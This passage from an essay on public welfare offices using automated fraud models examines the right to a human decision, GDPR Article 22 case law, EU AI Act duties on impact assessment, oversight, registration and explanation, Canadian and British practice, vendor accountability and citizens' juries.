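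Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call on 30 November 2026 for humans always to retain control over AI does not clearly support this side, because a government can consistently require human control of an AI system without requiring a human to decide each case. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham was mainly worried about advanced AI that could improve itself without human direction. The first of his four proposed guardrails is that AI does what we want and that we can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The welfare office could meet that standard by monitoring its model and being able to switch it off, even if the model decided every case. Britain had already loosened its own restrictions on fully automated decisions in a 2025 data law.

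### Would a good machine decision do?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq finds the usual grounds for such a right weak. Officials make mistakes and discriminate, as machines do, and many people who get a human decision never get a proper hearing. A neural network is hard to inspect, but we can't directly inspect a caseworker's reasons for distrusting someone either. If we object to error, bias or the lack of reasons, Huq thinks we should demand protection against those things directly. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that respects fair procedure, privacy and equality.

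Human decisions can be arbitrary. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared American immigration judges who heard similar cases. A Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Both judges were human and could have shown mercy, but that was little help to the people assigned to the stricter one.

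Huq's argument works well against anyone who wants humans to decide because they think humans decide better. It doesn't really answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who would object even to a machine that was never wrong. Calibration in the statistical sense isn't enough either. If the welfare office said that 14% of its flags were right, and 14% were, its claim would be perfectly calibrated, but the payments of 4,950 honest people would still stop.

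One compromise is to let machines approve but not refuse. The model could clear recipients on its own, but only a person could stop a payment. That person could still show mercy to those who need it, and most of the staff time would be saved because the model clears more than 94,000 people. However, some fraudsters would get through. The compromise doesn't work where one person's gain is another's loss, as when 40 families apply for one council flat and approving one means refusing the other 39.

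Probably only a few decisions should always be made by humans. Sending someone to prison, taking a child from its parents and deporting a person who may face torture are good candidates, because the mistakes are terrible and the law requires a judgment about a particular person. Decisions about benefit payments are less clear. If an office wrongly stops a tenant's benefits, it can repay the money later, but it can't restore a flat the tenant has lost in the meantime. If it kept paying rent money during investigations, its mistakes would be reversible and the case for delegating would be much stronger. Whether a public body may delegate a decision therefore depends partly on what it arranges to happen after the decision is made.

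### Legal authority

If the welfare office is in the European Union, it needs a law that allows the arrangement before it looks at error rates. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A welfare office would normally need such a law, because someone who depends on the money can't freely refuse consent.

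An office might reply that its decisions aren't solely automated because a reviewer can override them. That reply became riskier after *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and the lender made the decisions. As the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In what Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes as its first chance to interpret Article 22, the court also treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

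The court was worried about a gap in legal protection. If the lender alone were treated as making the decision, the applicant could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Judge Lin saw much the same problem in Workday's reading of American law.

When the reviewer at the welfare office doesn't reach a file in time, the model alone decides the case. Even when she does, the office draws strongly on the score. The judgment doesn't define how much reliance is too much, so the office could argue that its reliance is acceptable, but a cautious manager would first ask the legislature for a clear rule.

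Without one, it may be unclear whether a decision exists at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter telling him that a certain sum would settle his debt. He paid it, and the tax office then demanded more interest. Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision requires a mental process, and that no official had gone through one before the letter went out. The third judge thought the law had to adapt to the way agencies now work. The tax office was not bound by its computer's letter, a result uncomfortably close to the one Air Canada sought unsuccessfully.

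Australia's social security law treats a computer's decision as the decision of the department's head. This gives benefit recipients someone to challenge, but it doesn't make an unlawful decision lawful, as the Robodebt scheme showed.

### The impact assessment

The EU's AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits as high-risk. Under *Article 27* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, a public body must assess the effects of most high-risk systems on people's fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment has six parts, and if the manager of the welfare office were honest, hers might look like this:

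| What the office must describe | What the manager would have to write |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | A flag stops payments after a week unless a reviewer objects |
| For how long and how often | Continuously, with no end date |
| Who is likely to be affected | All 100,000 recipients, and perhaps one district more than others |
| The specific risks of harm | About 4,950 honest people lose payments, and some can't pay their rent |
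| Human oversight | A reviewer spends two minutes on each file |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including complaints | Nothing yet |

A manager who has filled in the fourth row can't say afterwards that nobody could have known, because the assessment is a dated record of what the manager expected. It therefore provides evidence for the knowledge condition that no philosophical argument can.

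The assessment is weaker as protection for recipients. The office must notify the national supervisory authority of the results, but Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval, and an alarming assessment doesn't by itself prevent the launch. The duty applies to the first use. After that, the office must update the information when it considers that something has changed. This rule is lenient for an office whose model changes every night, because the office may not be checking for changes.

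Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a 2019 government policy, covers systems that make or support administrative decisions in most federal departments. Each department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and its answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. Level I is for decisions with little effect that people can easily reverse, and Level IV is for very serious and irreversible ones. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The department must also publish the results of the assessment.

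If a Canadian department ran the welfare model, it could claim Level II because it can restore payments, while a recipient facing eviction would say Level III. The scoring also gives departments a reason to take precautions. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for consultation, testing and similar measures gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. Level III starts just above 50%, so a system that scored 56% would drop to Level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision, though the recipient might have preferred one. Because the directive is an internal policy, she can't simply sue for breach of it, but a court might consider it when judging whether the department acted fairly.

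### The public register

Outsiders can't question a system they haven't heard of. *Article 26* of the AI Act requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems and bars them from using any that are missing from the EU's database. The office's entry includes a summary of its impact assessment, so a journalist or a tenants' group could learn that the model exists and roughly what the office expected it to do, without the months of negotiation that the reporters in Rotterdam needed.

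Developers of some products can avoid this by concluding that their system poses no significant risk, even though it belongs to one of the listed high-risk categories. They must still register the system, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has deleted the requirement to include a short summary of their grounds. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the public now sees only the conclusion and the legal exemption behind it. The EU wanted to reduce paperwork, though removing a short summary seems to reduce it very little. The welfare model couldn't use this exemption, because the Act always treats systems in these categories as high-risk if they profile people.

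### Notice and explanation

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but it doesn't specify when. A line in the small print of an application form might be enough, but a benefit recipient would be helped far more by a letter on the day the model flags her, a week before her payments stop.

She is then entitled to an explanation. Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, people seriously affected by such a decision can demand that the deployer clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The office is the deployer here, so it can't send its recipients to the software company.

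The EU's highest court considered what a good explanation contains in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a GDPR case. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she could demand to know how the procedure had used her data to reach that result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it has to show that information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs her interests against the agency's.

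For the welfare office, such a letter might tell the recipient that her declared income in May was €310 below her employer's figure, and that the model wouldn't have flagged her if the two had matched. She could answer that her employer had entered a bonus twice. A letter could just as accurately tell her that the model wouldn't have flagged her if she lived across the river, but the office would then be admitting that it had no good reason to flag her. This is probably why the manager should read a few dozen of these letters before sending any.

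### Appeal

An explanation doesn't restore a recipient's payments, so she also needs a way to appeal. *AI regulation* (2021), from acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, summarises a white paper in which the Plattform Lernende Systeme called for quick and easy complaint procedures. Speed matters a great deal to a recipient whose rent is due, and the simplest way to make sure she has the money in time is to keep paying her until her appeal is decided.

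An office might prefer appeals to careful checks beforehand because appeals can take less staff time. Suppose each appeal takes two hours. If all 4,950 wrongly flagged people appealed, the office would need 9,900 hours, more than three times the 2,875 hours needed to review every flag for half an hour. If only one in ten appealed, it would need 990 hours. So appeals save time only because most of the honest people who lose money never make one. As with the reviews in Australian aged care, the lack of appeals isn't evidence that the system was right.

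The results of appeals also need to reach whoever controls the model. If a tribunal cancels 200 flags for the same reason and the office only repays those 200 people, the next person with the same problem will have to appeal too.

### The power to stop

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, though the experiments on reviewers suggest that awareness won't be enough. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the developer and the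 supervisory authority.

"Reason to think" makes it easy for a busy manager to delay. It would be better to set a trigger before the launch, and a crude one would do for the welfare model. If nightly updates raised the share of honest people flagged from 5% to 8%, the total number of flags would rise from 5,750 to 8,720. Anyone could see that increase without investigating any files. The only innocent explanation would be that fraud had become almost five times as common. The office could decide that whenever flags rise by a fifth, the model stops and payments continue until someone has found the cause. This wouldn't catch a model that flagged the same number of people but more honest ones, so the office would still need its random samples.

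An office can realistically stop a system only if it can do its work without the system. If it has dismissed its investigators, it will find reasons to leave the model running.

Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is very short for benefit decisions. People often discover mistakes in them only after debts have built up, and the Robodebt litigation concerned decisions up to eleven years old.

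### Deadlines and compliance

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Under the original AI Act they would have applied from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 14, 26 and 27 to 2 December 2027 for systems like the welfare model. The stated reasons include delays to technical standards and to the setting up of national authorities. The EU didn't postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, which are the only systems the article covers. Recipients therefore probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

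A system already in use on that date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including public authority compliance deadline for legacy high-risk AI systems* also gives 2030 as the deadline for existing systems. An office that launched its model in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years more to comply than one that launched a month later. It isn't obvious whether a model's design changes significantly when it retrains itself every night. Until the rules apply, a recipient has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

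Canada's experience suggests that rules don't guarantee compliance. In 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 automated tools in the Canadian federal government. At the time, the government's portal held only about twenty impact assessments. This doesn't mean there were 280 violations, because many of the tools don't decide anything about individuals and some are older than the directive that requires the assessments. But outsiders had to compile a list that citizens might have expected the government to provide.

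Britain had similar trouble. Central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) found that only 33 had been published by January 2025.

Some deployers don't seem to know which duties are theirs. A consultant who prepares organisations for Articles 26 and 27 writes in an IAPP article that the same gaps in evidence keep turning up, including the belief that "that is the vendor's job". This belief would leave a recipient with nobody to ask, but we can't tell how common it is from one consultant's experience with clients.

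### When a company supplies the decision

Buying a system instead of building it changes who knows what. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) start from an ideal in which everything a system does serves the official's goal as she intended, and she understands how relying on it affects her own thinking. They then explain that real delegation can fall short of this ideal when responsibility is spread over many people, when somebody else's goals are built into the system, or when the official doesn't understand it.

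In one example, a public employee rates job applicants with software that isn't suited to the post. Nobody trained her properly, her boss encourages everyone to use the software, and she has no time to assess applicants any other way. When a rejected applicant asks why, she says she thought the ratings were the fairest and most accurate method available. This is a bad reason, but she can't know that. The boss who set the time limits may not owe the applicant an explanation. So the applicant can get a truthful answer from the person he is entitled to ask and still not learn why he was rejected.

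Loi and Spielkamp also imagine a software company whose chief executive has better moral principles than the government. She quietly builds them into the product, and citizens end up better off. Loi and Spielkamp think something has still gone wrong, because the citizens are living under a benign technocracy instead of governing themselves.

Public offices have always relied on outsiders' ideas, including forms that consultants designed, but anyone who can read can examine a form. If the chief executive's principles are better, she can propose them, and elected politicians can adopt them where voters can see it. The problem in the example is that no official knew there was a choice to make. Something similar may happen at the welfare office if the developer sets the default cut-off and the manager never changes it.

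Citizens don't need to read the code themselves. Loi and Spielkamp argue that auditors can hold an office to account on the public's behalf if they have a right to truthful answers to specific questions and somebody has the power to impose sanctions. Auditors are of little use if the software company can refuse them access. Yet when Loi and Spielkamp compared 16 guidelines on AI in the public sector, they found that some described processes that amounted to auditing but were unclear about the auditors' rights and goals.

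The German white paper gives the plainest answer to who is responsible. It proposes that, between businesses, the user of an AI system should generally be responsible for its results under contract law. In the public sector, the state "should bear full responsibility" under public law for discriminatory or harmful consequences. This clarifies, at least for public bodies, a question that the Plattform's page on law and ethics didn't settle.

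An office that is fully responsible for a decision shouldn't be solely responsible for it. The recipient deals with the office, which owes her the money, the apology and the reasons. The office can recover its costs from a developer that hid a fault, if the contract allows it. Leaving a city and a software company to argue about a contract is much fairer than making a recipient without rent money work out which of them to blame.

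The idea has support from people who otherwise disagree about the state. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Reason Foundation, calls for enforceable accountability for what agencies do with AI, whether they or their vendors run it. At a hearing of a UK Parliament committee, Baroness Chakrabarti quoted a government department's evidence that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". In the EU, a public office cannot avoid the impact assessment by handing over the whole service, because private bodies that provide public services, for instance in housing or social care, must also carry one out, as *Recital 96* of the AI Act explains.

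However, an office's responsibility means little if its contract keeps it from exercising that responsibility. The office needs the right to test the model on its own files, see every version, and show the results to auditors and courts. It also needs the right to end the contract without losing its records.

A public office may have to insist on even more when buying an AI agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Forty clearly described how agents used tools, and 37 clearly described how their activity was monitored. Only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one described how anybody could contest it. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose technically detailed documents, so a random selection might have looked worse. Developers may have safeguards that they don't describe,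 and the study wasn't specific to public bodies. Still, an office can't promise its recipients an appeal against an agent's action if it doesn't know whether anyone can identify that action, let alone undo it.

### A say before the launch

People can appeal a decision only after the harm is done, and an election is an imprecise way to express an opinion about a fraud model. Some cities consult the public earlier. Since 2017, Seattle departments have had to publish an impact report, invite public comment and get the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. By contrast, Article 27 of the AI Act does not require an office to consult the people its system will affect.

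*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) bears on the worry that ordinary people can't judge such technical matters. It reports on two English citizens' juries of 18 people each. Over five days, the jurors heard from experts and considered whether they would accept a less accurate system in return for explanations. Most preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. They cared more about explanations when the system was choosing job applicants or deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme. That distinction is sensible, and a single rule for all AI systems would not allow for it.

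The welfare office could let a jury choose its cut-off. Suppose raising it would reduce the number of fraudsters caught from 800 to 600 and the number of honest people flagged from 4,950 to 990. The lower cut-off then catches 200 more fraudsters but flags 3,960 more honest people, or about 20 for each extra fraudster caught. Anyone who has waited for a payment can have a reasonable opinion about whether that trade-off is acceptable.

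If one adult in ten in the city receives benefits, a random jury of 24 would include two or three recipients, and the other jurors would be deciding about a risk they don't bear. The office could reserve half the seats for recipients and publish the two groups' votes separately. It should also consult the jury before it signs the contract, because once it has paid for the software and reassigned the caseworkers, acting on a jury's rejection would be very expensive. Even unanimous approval wouldn't authorise the office to stop an honest person's rent money without a good reason to suspect her.
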